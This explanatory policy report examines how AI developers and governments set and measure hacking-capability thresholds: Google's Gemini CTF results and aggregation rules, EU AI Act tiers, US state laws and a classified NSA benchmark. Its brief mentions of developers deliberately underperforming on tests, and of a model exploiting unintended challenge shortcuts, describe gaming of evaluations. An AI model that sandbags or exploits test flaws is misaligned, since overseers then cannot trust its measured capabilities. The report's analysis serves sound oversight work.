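Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that a challenge counts as solved if at least one attempt captures the flag. Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty. The last column below shows the chance that a challenge with a true solve rate of 1% would count as solved.

| Model | Attempts per hard challenge | Hard challenges solved | Alert threshold reached? | Chance of counting a 1% solve |
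|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10–30 | 0 of 12 in the text | No | 10–26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 6 of 12 | Yes, for the first time | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 50 | No separate figure | Yes | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 11 of 12 | Yes | 53% |

Google reports 6 of 12 challenges solved for its Gemini 2.5 models in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, had 200 attempts per challenge, which gives an 87% chance of at least one success on a challenge it solves 1% of the time.

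Google increased the number of attempts for newer models to improve its chances of detecting rare successes. It accepts that this makes generations harder to compare, because it considers it more important to measure the newest models accurately than older ones, which are further from the critical level. But Gemini 3 Pro had fewer attempts than 2.5 Pro, though more than Deep Think, so extra attempts cannot explain why it scored higher than 2.5 Pro. Google also gave Gemini 3 Pro a longer step limit and new tools, including web search, which could explain part of the improvement.

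Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges, but on two of them it found a shortcut the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the logs and counted both as solved, because they concluded that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them as intended. Without those two, the score would have been 9 of 12, still well above the earlier models' result.

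A different aggregation rule could have changed the alert. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean solve rate across the hard set could have been anywhere from 0.5%, if it solved each of its six challenges only once in 100 attempts, to 50%, if it solved them every time. For Gemini 3 Pro, the mean could have been between 1.2% and 92%. If a challenge counted as solved only when at least half the attempts succeeded, either model could have scored anywhere from zero to its published total. Google has not published the number of successes on each challenge, so outsiders cannot tell how much of either score came from rare solves.

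Google does not say how many hard challenges a model must solve to set off the alert. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none, or perhaps one, and did not set it off, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six and did. If the trigger is simply a count of hard challenges solved and stayed the same between models, the cut-off would lie between one and six. If it is one, a single success in 100 attempts at one challenge would be enough.

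### Whether one success in 75 is the right rule

Google wants to use the challenges to estimate how much a model reduces the average cost of a high-impact attack. To interpret the results, it studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. One or two experts per case estimated the cost of each stage and how much of that stage AI could automate.

With this aim, counting a single success makes sense when attempts are cheap and failures are harmless. Suppose a run costs $10 and the model succeeds once in 75 runs. A working exploit then costs the attacker $750 on average, compared with $5,000 to have an expert write one.

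The rule makes less sense for avoiding detection, one of the four skills that the benchmark covers. A model that stays hidden in one attempt out of 75 may have set off alarms in the other 74, but Google's rule counts this the same as staying hidden in all 75. A separate cut-off based on the solve rate for the evasion challenges would fit the threat better.

In its tests of AI research ability, Google already changes its scoring rule to suit the task. It gives the model 16 attempts of two hours each, a total budget of 32 hours, and usually counts the best score. On one task, the model cannot see its score and so cannot tell which attempt was best, so Google uses the average. The time budget is also a clear reason for the number of attempts, and the hacking tests have no such reason for theirs.

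### Why Google judged the critical level not reached

After Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the hard challenges, the original benchmark could no longer show how far the model was from the critical level. Google had expected this and had worked with the same outside partner on 13 harder challenges. Each simulates a complete attack with several stages, such as scouting a network, exploiting a flaw, mapping the machines inside and exploiting a second flaw. Together they cover all seven attack chains.

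Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 from start to finish. From this preliminary result, Google concluded that the model was above the alert threshold but below the critical level. Outside testers found the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but had difficulty with hard ones. Google considered these findings consistent with its own results.

The score would be zero under any aggregation rule based on complete solves, but how low a solve rate that implies depends on the number of attempts. If Google made 75 attempts at each new challenge, as it did on the original benchmark, the model's solve rate on any one of them could be as high as 3.9% at 95% confidence. A model that solves a challenge in 1% of runs would fail all 75 attempts 47% of the time. The report also gives no partial scores for the 13 challenges, so readers cannot see whether the model stopped at the first stage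 or the last. Google DeepMind's milestone method, described earlier, could provide an estimate for attacks that the model never finishes.

The two judgements rest on different sets of challenges, so the size of the gap can't be measured from the scores. A model that solves 11 of the 12 challenges in the first set might be one small improvement away from solving several in the second, or several generations away. A single generation can gain a lot, as when the score rose from 6 to 11 between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Google has also not said how many of the 13 challenges a model would have to solve to reach the critical level. Its cybersecurity experts review the results and decide.

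Google adds a safety margin to this judgement to allow for the limits of its tests and threat analysis. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards. The European Union's code of practice also uses a safety margin. Google has not published the size of its margin, so outsiders cannot check whether one or two complete attacks would fall within it.

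Google released Gemini 3 Pro with protections against cyber misuse as a precaution, although the model had crossed only the alert threshold and not the critical level. Crossing the alert threshold therefore led to more than a closer assessment. The protections reduce the harm if the tests missed something, but Google did not have to prepare a safety case.

Whether a model reaches a threshold can depend on the framework as well as the model. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for biological and similar weapons. Google at first could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level, but later concluded that it had not. In September 2025, Google revised the framework to focus more directly on expected real-world harm. Under the new version, the later Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for these weapons, though Google kept the safeguards. In cyber, Gemini 3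 Pro was above the alert threshold under the revised framework too.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google published only a summary of the tests. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the model reached no new alert thresholds compared with Gemini 3 Pro. The cyber alert had been on since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it could not show whether a model was slightly above the threshold or close to the critical level.

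In October 2026 Google published much more about its next major model, in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. The executive summary, as Mowshowitz quotes it in *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes a significant rise in dangerous capabilities over earlier Gemini models. Google writes that it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is "approaching" several thresholds, including Cyber uplift level 1.

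This wording is weaker than the label in Google's earlier report. Under the rule for doubtful cases, a model that may be at the critical level must have safeguards. An alert threshold is meant to identify models that may be approaching that level, and Gemini models had been in that position for more than a year. The phrase alone doesn't show whether Google treated Argon as possibly having reached the level or only as closer to it than its predecessors.

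Google added safeguards because of the new capabilities, and the report describes a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program. It also covers tests of how well the cyber safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them.

Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length of 217 pages but found that he often could not tell what a score meant. He also noted that developers increasingly run many tests and then judge the results as a whole. He thinks this works if a company follows the spirit of its rules, but not if it only wants to appear safe. In his view, the major developers' decisions had been reasonable so far, but none of them was willing to commit to anything. A stated cut-off for the end-to-end challenges would be such a commitment, even if Google kept the right to act earlier.

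### Yellow and red lines in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025. A yellow line is an early-warning indicator, and a red line is a threshold that they consider intolerable to cross. The two lines create three zones:

| Zone | Position | Response |
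|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red | Above the red line | Suspension of development, deployment or both |

In the first technical report based on the framework, from July 2025, none of the tested models crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Those results predate the large improvements in models' hacking ability in 2026, so they are weak evidence about current models.

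Both Shanghai lines have stricter consequences than Google's. The yellow line leads directly to safeguards and limits on deployment, whereas Google's alert threshold formally requires only an assessment and a response plan. The red line can stop development, while Google's critical level for hacking allows it to continue.

At Google DeepMind, a single success on a hard task can move a model across the lower line only if the model is one challenge short of the cut-off. Under Shanghai AI Laboratory's definitions, an early-warning indicator can be one success, a high average score or anything in between, so whether one success is enough depends on the aggregation rule that testers choose for each benchmark.

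A mistaken alert would also do more harm under the Shanghai design, since it would restrict a model instead of prompting another look. Testers could guard against this by checking the log of a first success, fixing any fault in the task and then running it another 100 times. A success that came from a leaked answer should not recur once the leak is gone. A model with a true solve rate of 1% would have a 63% chance of succeeding again, so failure in all 100 runs would not rule out that it can solve the task.

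## How European and US state laws use capability thresholds

Google and Shanghai AI Laboratory chose their own warning thresholds. Legislators could set one threshold for every developer, but neither the European Union nor the US states with laws on the most powerful models seem to have done so for hacking. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use training compute to identify the models that need attention, then rely largely on developers to define capability thresholds and choose the tests used to apply them.

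### Article 51 and the compute presumption

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly capable models that could cause harm on a large scale. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out two ways for a model to get this status:

- It has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks.
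- The European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria listed in Annex XIII of the Act. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of scientists.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. This presumption applies without any test of the model. A model below this threshold can still be classified as having systemic risk, based on its measured abilities or a Commission decision.

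Article 51 contains no benchmark score. It requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, when the compute figure needs changing or benchmarks need adding to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a benchmark cut-off this way. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating the compute figure. Experts and EU governments had urged it to do so because the figure dates from 2023 and tens of models were likely to pass it within months.

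Even if the Commission adds a benchmark, it may not be one for hacking. The explanatory text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* states that thresholds and benchmarks should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A set of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges measures one dangerous skill and could miss a model that is dangerous in other ways.

### A proposed benchmark score for the AI Act

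The Commission's research service has published a method for building a general score (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*). The method starts from the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. A fixed score would go out of date as models improve, so the report recommends revising the method every six months.

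The method combines existing benchmarks of general ability, such as tests of science, mathematics and programming. It weights each benchmark using principal components analysis, a statistical technique that finds the main pattern of variation in a set of scores. The regulator then compares a model's weighted score with a cut-off based on a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the enforcement authority to set the cut-off, because it depends on legal and policy considerations as well as risk. They also discuss ways to stop companies from deliberately doing badly on the tests.

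One of the suggested benchmarks is HumanEval, the programming test on which Codex scored 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. Suppose a model has the same results on HumanEval and scores 80%, 60% and 70% on three other benchmarks. Its average score is about 60% if the regulator counts single attempts and about 70% if one success in 100 attempts is enough. With a cut-off of 65%, the model's legal status would depend on the number of attempts allowed. A delegated act based on such a score would have to specify that number for every benchmark it used.

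### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

Once a model has the status, its developer can use the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to demonstrate compliance, though following it is not conclusive proof. The safety and security chapter, from working groups whose chairs included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, requires each developer that signs to write a framework. It must contain:

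- the developer's systemic risk tiers, with a description and justification of each tier and of how the developer uses it;
- an outline of the safeguards needed once a model reaches each tier;
- an estimate of when the developer will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached;
- the occasions on which the developer will run extra tests.

"Risk tier" is another term for a capability threshold. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that tiers must be measurable, based on model capabilities and defined in advance. Developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but they must commit to the criteria beforehand, so they cannot loosen the criteria just before a release.

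As with any benchmark trigger, that protection is incomplete if the framework omits the aggregation rule. The Code does not list an aggregation rule among the required contents, although a regulator could argue that describing and justifying the use of a measurable tier requires giving one. If the framework includes the rule, the regulator can see any later change to it, because every update needs a log of what changed and why.

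The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the EU market, and lighter tests throughout its development. Developers may schedule the lighter tests by time, training compute or stage of development, and the tests do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. Their results can lead the developer to widen the assessment, so they work somewhat like an alert threshold. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts, a light test with five runs of that task would record no solves 59% of the time. The full assessment before release gives the developer another chance to detect the ability, but by then the model may have been in internal use for months.

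### What a measurable cyber tier could look like

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers, drawn mainly from the Code's safety chapter. Its cyber tier applies to a model that could carry out damaging attacks on its own for no more than the cost of hiring human experts. METR's test is whether the model, with proper elicitation, can solve "with 50% reliability" hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the company must also verify the identity of users who want its advanced hacking abilities.

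This threshold is more precise than the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google because it states both a difficulty and a success rate, but it still leaves some choices open. Suppose a benchmark has ten eight-hour challenges. One model solves five of them every time and never solves the others, so its mean solve rate is 50% and it reaches the tier. Another model solves each challenge in 45% of runs and does not reach it. With two attempts at each challenge, the second model would solve about seven of the ten on average, while the first would still solve five.

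METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that the listed safeguards might not be sufficient. It revised the template in November 2025 to also draw on California's law. In the revised version, METR (2025) says it does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

The template also calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and for safety margins that depend on how uncertain the results are. Tests must have internal validity (the score reflects the ability and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Reproducibility would require a developer to write down the number of runs, their length and the aggregation rule, because a second team needs these to reproduce a score, but different developers could still make different choices.

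### Forecasts that depend on the rule

The required estimates of future progress have the same problem. The Commission has discussed these estimates with the companies that signed the Code and is considering aggregate forecasts for the whole industry, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*.

Suppose two developers expect the solve rate on a certain attack to double every four months, and both define the tier as a 50% chance of success. The tier begins at a solve rate of 50% if a developer allows one attempt, but at 6.7% if it allows ten, because 1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 is about 50%. Rising from 6.7% to 50% takes 2.9 doublings, so the dates they predict for reaching the tier would differ by almost a year even if they forecast the same solve rates. An industry average of such dates would be meaningless unless the Commission first converted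 them to a common rule.

### Who checks in the EU

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gets an unredacted copy of each framework within five business days of its adoption. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of requests concerned model security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

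If a developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. This can help detect rare successes, because a regulator with access to the model can run a task 300 times where the developer ran it ten times. Requesting documents that give the number of runs and successes on every task could achieve much of the same at lower cost. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about how qualified and independent outside evaluators need to be.

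### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed risky in the EU but would not be covered by California's law.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they apply safeguards in response. The law does not set a benchmark or a cut-off, so a developer could comply with a threshold described in words and a promise of expert review. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, write that SB 53 obliges developers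 to specify measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards and disclosure, which is stricter than a duty to describe an approach.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow a similar model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws hold developers to their own commitments, so a vague commitment is hard to break.

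*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how California should put its law into practice. Under the approach the title describes, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies get powers to verify their claims. The report presents this as a reasonable response to uncertainty, since early rules might entrench ineffective policies while waiting could leave the public exposed. It also says California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

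Among the choices that the report identifies for California is how detailed the frameworks should be. For a hacking threshold, the level of detail determines what anyone can verify:

| What the framework states | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| "Significantly helps with sophisticated attacks" | Whether the developer made a judgement |
| The same, plus a benchmark and a 50% cut-off | Whether the published score is above or below 50% |
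| The same, plus the number and length of runs and the aggregation rule | Whether the score follows from the developer's own rule |
| The same, plus runs and successes for each task | Whether a different rule would have changed the verdict |

A state agency that receives only the second level of detail could confirm that a score is accurate without learning whether the model solves tasks on most attempts or only rarely.

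### One threshold, two verdicts

Suppose two developers publish the same commitment: "We will apply our strongest cyber safeguards if a model solves at least half of the tasks in our expert hacking benchmark." They use the same 20 tasks and their models are equally capable, but Developer A scores by pass@1 and Developer B by pass@10.

| Number of tasks | Solve rate on each | Expected solves, pass@1 | Expected solves, pass@10 |
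|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 20% | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 5% | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All 20 | | 5.1 (25.5%) | 11.8 (58.8%) |

Developer B has to apply its strongest safeguards, but Developer A doesn't. Most of the gap comes from the 12 tasks that the models solve in 5% or 20% of runs. Developer A's model would reach the cut-off only if its solve rates quadrupled, up to a maximum of 100% on any task.

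Both developers may be complying with the law. Each has defined a threshold, published it and applied it consistently. Each can also justify its rule by the threat it fears. Developer A might fear attacks on well-defended networks, while Developer B might fear attacks that criminals can rehearse. Developer A is 24.5 points below its cut-off, so only a very large safety margin would give the two developers the same verdict.

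Regulators, customers and journalists who saw only the two scores might conclude that Developer B's model was more than twice as capable. This would penalise the developer with the more cautious rule, so companies have a reason to prefer pass@1, whatever threat they have in mind.

### Whether the law should fix the rule

The argument for leaving the rule to developers is partly about speed. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Hacking benchmarks have gone from nearly unsolvable to nearly useless in about a year. If a legislature had written a pass@10 score on Cybench into law as a trigger, every leading model would now meet it. Developers also have much of the relevant expertise. The right number of attempts depends on the threat, so a single number for every attack would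 be wrong for some of them.

A common rule would make results comparable and remove the advantage of choosing a lenient rule. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to begin work on a "gold standard" for risk tiers. They favoured quantitative tiers because these clarify the link between a dangerous ability and the expected harm, with structured qualitative methods where quantitative tiers aren't possible. They pointed to nuclear safety and aviation, where quantitative risk modelling is best practice. The organisers acknowledged that a complete standard needs further work.

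The objections to a common rule apply mostly to a fixed benchmark and a fixed verdict, and much less to a common reporting format. A regulator could require every developer to publish pass@1 and pass@10 on whatever benchmark it uses, along with the token budget and the results for each task, and let the developer argue for which number should determine its duty. In the example above, both companies would report a pass@1 of 25.5% and a pass@10 of 58.8%. Developer A could still choose pass@1, but would have to explain publicly why an attacker would get only one attempt. The main drawback is that detailed results on dangerous tasks might help attackers choose a model, so developers may have to give some of those results to the regulator in confidence.

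### From a benchmark score to a probability of harm

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, think thresholds have more basic problems than the counting rule. In a January 2026 paper, they criticise thresholds that rest only on capability benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios. Under a strict cut-off, a model just below the line counts as safe and one just above it as dangerous, although the probability of harm is nearly the same. Words such as "meaningful" and "significant" have no agreed measure. Developers often don't say whether they are judging what a novice or an expert could do with the model. Many also compare a new model with existing AI systems instead of with a world without AI, so each small increase in danger can come to seem normal.

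The paper also argues that companies focus too much on spectacular new attacks and neglect gradual improvements in common ones. That criticism was fairer at the start of 2026 than after the summer, when OpenAI's Astra successfully attacked hardened software. The criticism of benchmarks also doesn't fully describe what developers do, since OpenAI and Google both combine test scores with expert judgement. But neither company has published a structure for those judgements, and the paper tries to provide one.

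Its method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each variable depends on the ones that feed into it. The main steps are as follows:

1. Researchers take a threshold and break it into variables that they can measure or estimate, such as the quality of the attack code that a model writes.
2. They give each variable a few possible states and draw arrows to show which variables influence which.
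3. They estimate a starting probability for each variable that has no arrow leading into it, and conditional probabilities for the others. Benchmarks, tests by human attackers, incident records and expert opinion can all contribute, and an expert's estimate counts as if it were a data set whose size reflects the expert's confidence.
4. A computer calculates the probability of each final outcome, for instance that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.
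5. When new evidence arrives, such as a better test result, the computer updates every linked probability.
6. The researchers check the network against known patterns of attack, expert reviews and later incidents.

The paper's case study is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. It considers how AI could change the risk through more convincing text, better personalisation, automated infrastructure for running attacks, and a larger volume of messages. It also considers defences that use AI. Phishing suits the method because it is common and leaves more records than rarer attacks do.

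A much smaller network with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. In it, the chance that a criminal group causes serious harm depends on two independent conditions: whether its messages are of expert quality (60% likely) and whether the model builds working attack infrastructure (30% likely).

| Expert-quality messages | Working infrastructure | Probability of this combination | Chance of serious harm |
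|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 20% |
| Yes | No | 42% | 5% |
| No | Yes | 12% | 8% |
| No | No | 28% | 1% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives a 6.9% chance of serious harm. If a new model builds working infrastructure 80% of the time, that chance rises to 12.8%, and a regulator whose limit for tolerable risk was 10% would have to act.

This calculation still depends on the aggregation rule. If 30% is the solve rate in a single run, a criminal who can make ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of getting working infrastructure, and the risk is 14.9% instead of 6.9%. The advantage of a network is that it can include the number of attempts as a separate variable. If half of all groups try once and half try ten times, the risk is about 10.9%. Anyone who disagrees with that assumption can change it and recalculate the risk, whereas in an ordinary benchmark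 score the assumption is implicit in the choice of k.

Laws would still need a cut-off, since a duty either applies or does not. The duty would cover a developer at 10.1% but not one at 9.9%, just as with a benchmark threshold. Jackson and colleagues accept that the level of intolerable risk is a decision for society, not a statistical question.

Finding the numbers is the harder problem. In the invented example, the 20% chance of harm when both conditions hold would probably be an expert's guess. If one expert estimates 10% and another 40%, the overall risk is either 5.1% or 10.5%, which are on opposite sides of the limit. Jackson and colleagues concede that data on AI-enabled attacks are often unavailable and that experts disagree about the severity of threats nobody has yet seen. Reports from security companies, a major source of baseline figures, may exaggerate threats such as phishing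 because those companies sell protection against them. Networks that record only success or failure also leave out partial successes, which are often the only results from testing a very hard attack.

Researchers have used Bayesian networks to model ship collisions and accidents that spread through chemical plants, where data are also scarce. Those systems change slowly compared with AI models, whose hacking ability can change substantially between two updates of the Bayesian network. No data set yet exists for checking whether a network sets the limit of intolerable AI risk correctly. For now, the method is better suited to showing which assumptions a conclusion depends on than to deciding whether a legal duty applies.

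## The US order with a classified cyber benchmark

Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs US federal agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability and to set, also in secret, the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can then give the government early access to it. By early December 2026 the government had published neither the test nor the threshold, and no agency appears to have announced a designation. Neither the European Union nor any US state appears to have set a benchmark score for hacking.

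### What Section 3 provides

The official text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles electronic spying and military code-breaking) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to carry out two tasks:

- Under Section 3(a), they develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine the threshold for designation. The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate".
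- Under Section 3(b), they design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

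The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The order is also unclear about whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also judges each model, because the words "such a determination" follow a clause about determining the threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the NSA as setting the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, reads the order as giving the director the final decision on each model. If Hickok is right, the director might be able to designate a model that fell just short of the threshold.

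An earlier draft had a 90-day access period, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The final order shortened this to 30 days, counted back from release to trusted partners, which may come well before public release. The 30-day period doesn't limit the length of the test, because it applies to models that already count as covered. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that nobody has defined when the period starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when it ends.

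On paper, a designation does not require the developer to do anything, whereas OpenAI's High level requires safeguards. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, argued in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that although a developer can decline to hand over a model, the NSA can still label it without the developer's agreement, using a benchmark the developer can't see or contest. The order's text supports him, since Section 3(a) does not make designation depend on consent. In practice, the NSA needs access to a model to test it, so a developer could probably avoid an early label by not sharing the model before release. The order offers no way to challenge a label once it is assigned, because Section 5(c) rules out any right enforceable against the government.

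### Official statements and press reports

The government has released little information about the framework. On 3 August, a White House official said that it "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." He named no companies, and his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating or that any developer had supplied a model through it, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

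Most other details come from unnamed sources. Three told Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026) that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies. Officials met developers on 4 August to go over it. Forlini's sources (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026) said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. Forlini described the document as a "current draft", although the White House had called it complete the day before.

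Accounts of the outcome differ too. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies agreed to the arrangement. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House announced no agreements. Both could be true if the companies agreed informally.

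Nolan's article has the fullest description of the contents. Covered models are reportedly closed-source, meaning others can't download them, and must show state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials also reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible instead of early versions. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees would have limited access to it.

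The White House told major developers in August that the testing programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to Defense One. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. A score high enough to make a closed model covered would therefore not make an open one covered. This exemption may matter within months, given how soon the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese open models, because it relies on cooperation before release. The exemption also fits the administration's wider policy. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wants American open-source AI to be a leading choice around the world, according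 to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

The nonprofit Protect Democracy has tried to obtain the framework through the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked for the complete text on 7 August, and its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announced a lawsuit against four government bodies, filed on 1 September. The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) showed that the office had blacked out nearly everything of substance. The complaint in the lawsuit, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (Protect Democracy, 2026), alleges that new models are already going through the secret review, but no official appears to have confirmed this.

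In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers and who has access to it as unknown. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office issued a joint statement on AI and cryptography. The Paypers' report on it, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, mentions no designated model. The next day, the White House announced dates for a separate voluntary accord with six companies, including a 31 December deadline for signatories to hire an external auditor, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No comparable dates for the benchmark are public. OpenAI's own decision to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical does not show whether the NSA has designated that model.

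### What an outsider would need to predict a designation

A developer that wanted to know whether its next model would become a covered frontier model would need the information in this table.

| Information | Status | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Ability tested | Public | "Advanced cyber capabilities" |
| Who decides | Public | The NSA director, after consultation |
| Eligible models | Reported | Closed, state-of-the-art and a national security risk |
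| Version tested | Reported | As close to launch as possible |
| Tasks and their difficulty | Unknown | The order makes the benchmarking process classified |
| Runs per task | Unknown | Nothing |
| Token budget and tools | Unknown | Nothing |
| Safeguards on or off during the test | Unknown | Nothing |
| Aggregation rule | Unknown | Nothing |
| Cut-off | Unknown | The order requires a threshold but gives no figure |
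| Room for discretion | Partly public | The order does not tie the director to a score, and any limits in the framework are secret |

A developer can learn from the public items whom to ask, but can't predict the answer. If the NSA used a range like The Last Ones and required one finish, both the newer Claude Mythos Preview checkpoint and GPT-5.5 would qualify. If it required finishes in half the runs, only Mythos Preview would. On a test as hard as Zero Energy, both rules would now give the same result for the Astra models. The choice of rule could still matter for weaker models, and for all models if the NSA's tasks are harder.

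The reported "state-of-the-art" condition makes prediction even harder. It depends on other companies' models, so a score that qualifies in August might not qualify in December. The aggregation rule may also affect which model leads, as it did on the benchmark of business tasks.

### Reasons for secrecy and the objections to it

A classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect, as Hickok acknowledges. Secrecy also keeps the tasks from leaking into training data, a problem OpenAI worried about with ExploitBench. Developers would be more tempted to train on a government test that fed into national security decisions, and expert-level tasks are expensive to replace. De Mooy, who criticises the framework, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. The White House has defended withholding parts of the evaluation, according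 to TechRadar.

De Mooy mainly objects that developers cannot plan. She argues that a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will face review, and that officials should publish the standard of evidence and the categories of ability that lead to a designation. Hickok is more concerned about consistency, because smaller companies, researchers and journalists cannot know what the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it evenly.

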